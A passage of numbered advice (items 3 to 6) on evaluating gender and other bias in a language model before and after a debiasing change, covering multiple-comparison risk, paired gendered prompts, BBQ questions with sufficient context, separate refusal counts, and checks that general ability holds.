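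3. **Test several kinds of bias on at least two benchmarks.** Decide beforehand which results matter. With ten independent categories and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change by accident.

4. **Test prompts with stated and unstated gender.** Leave gender open to see whom the model writes about. Then state it, keep everything else the same, and compare how the model describes women and men. Give the same prompts to the model before and after the change.

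5. **Read open-ended responses and count refusals separately.** Include questions that do contain the answer. BBQ has a version of each question with enough context, for which declining is a mistake. A model that has learned to be fair should decline when the information is missing and answer when it is there.

6. **Measure general ability against a limit set in advance.** Include the loss on ordinary held-out text, reading and reasoning tasks, and the work the model is meant to do. Run these tests with any debiasing prompt switched on, since a prompt can also make ordinary answers worse.
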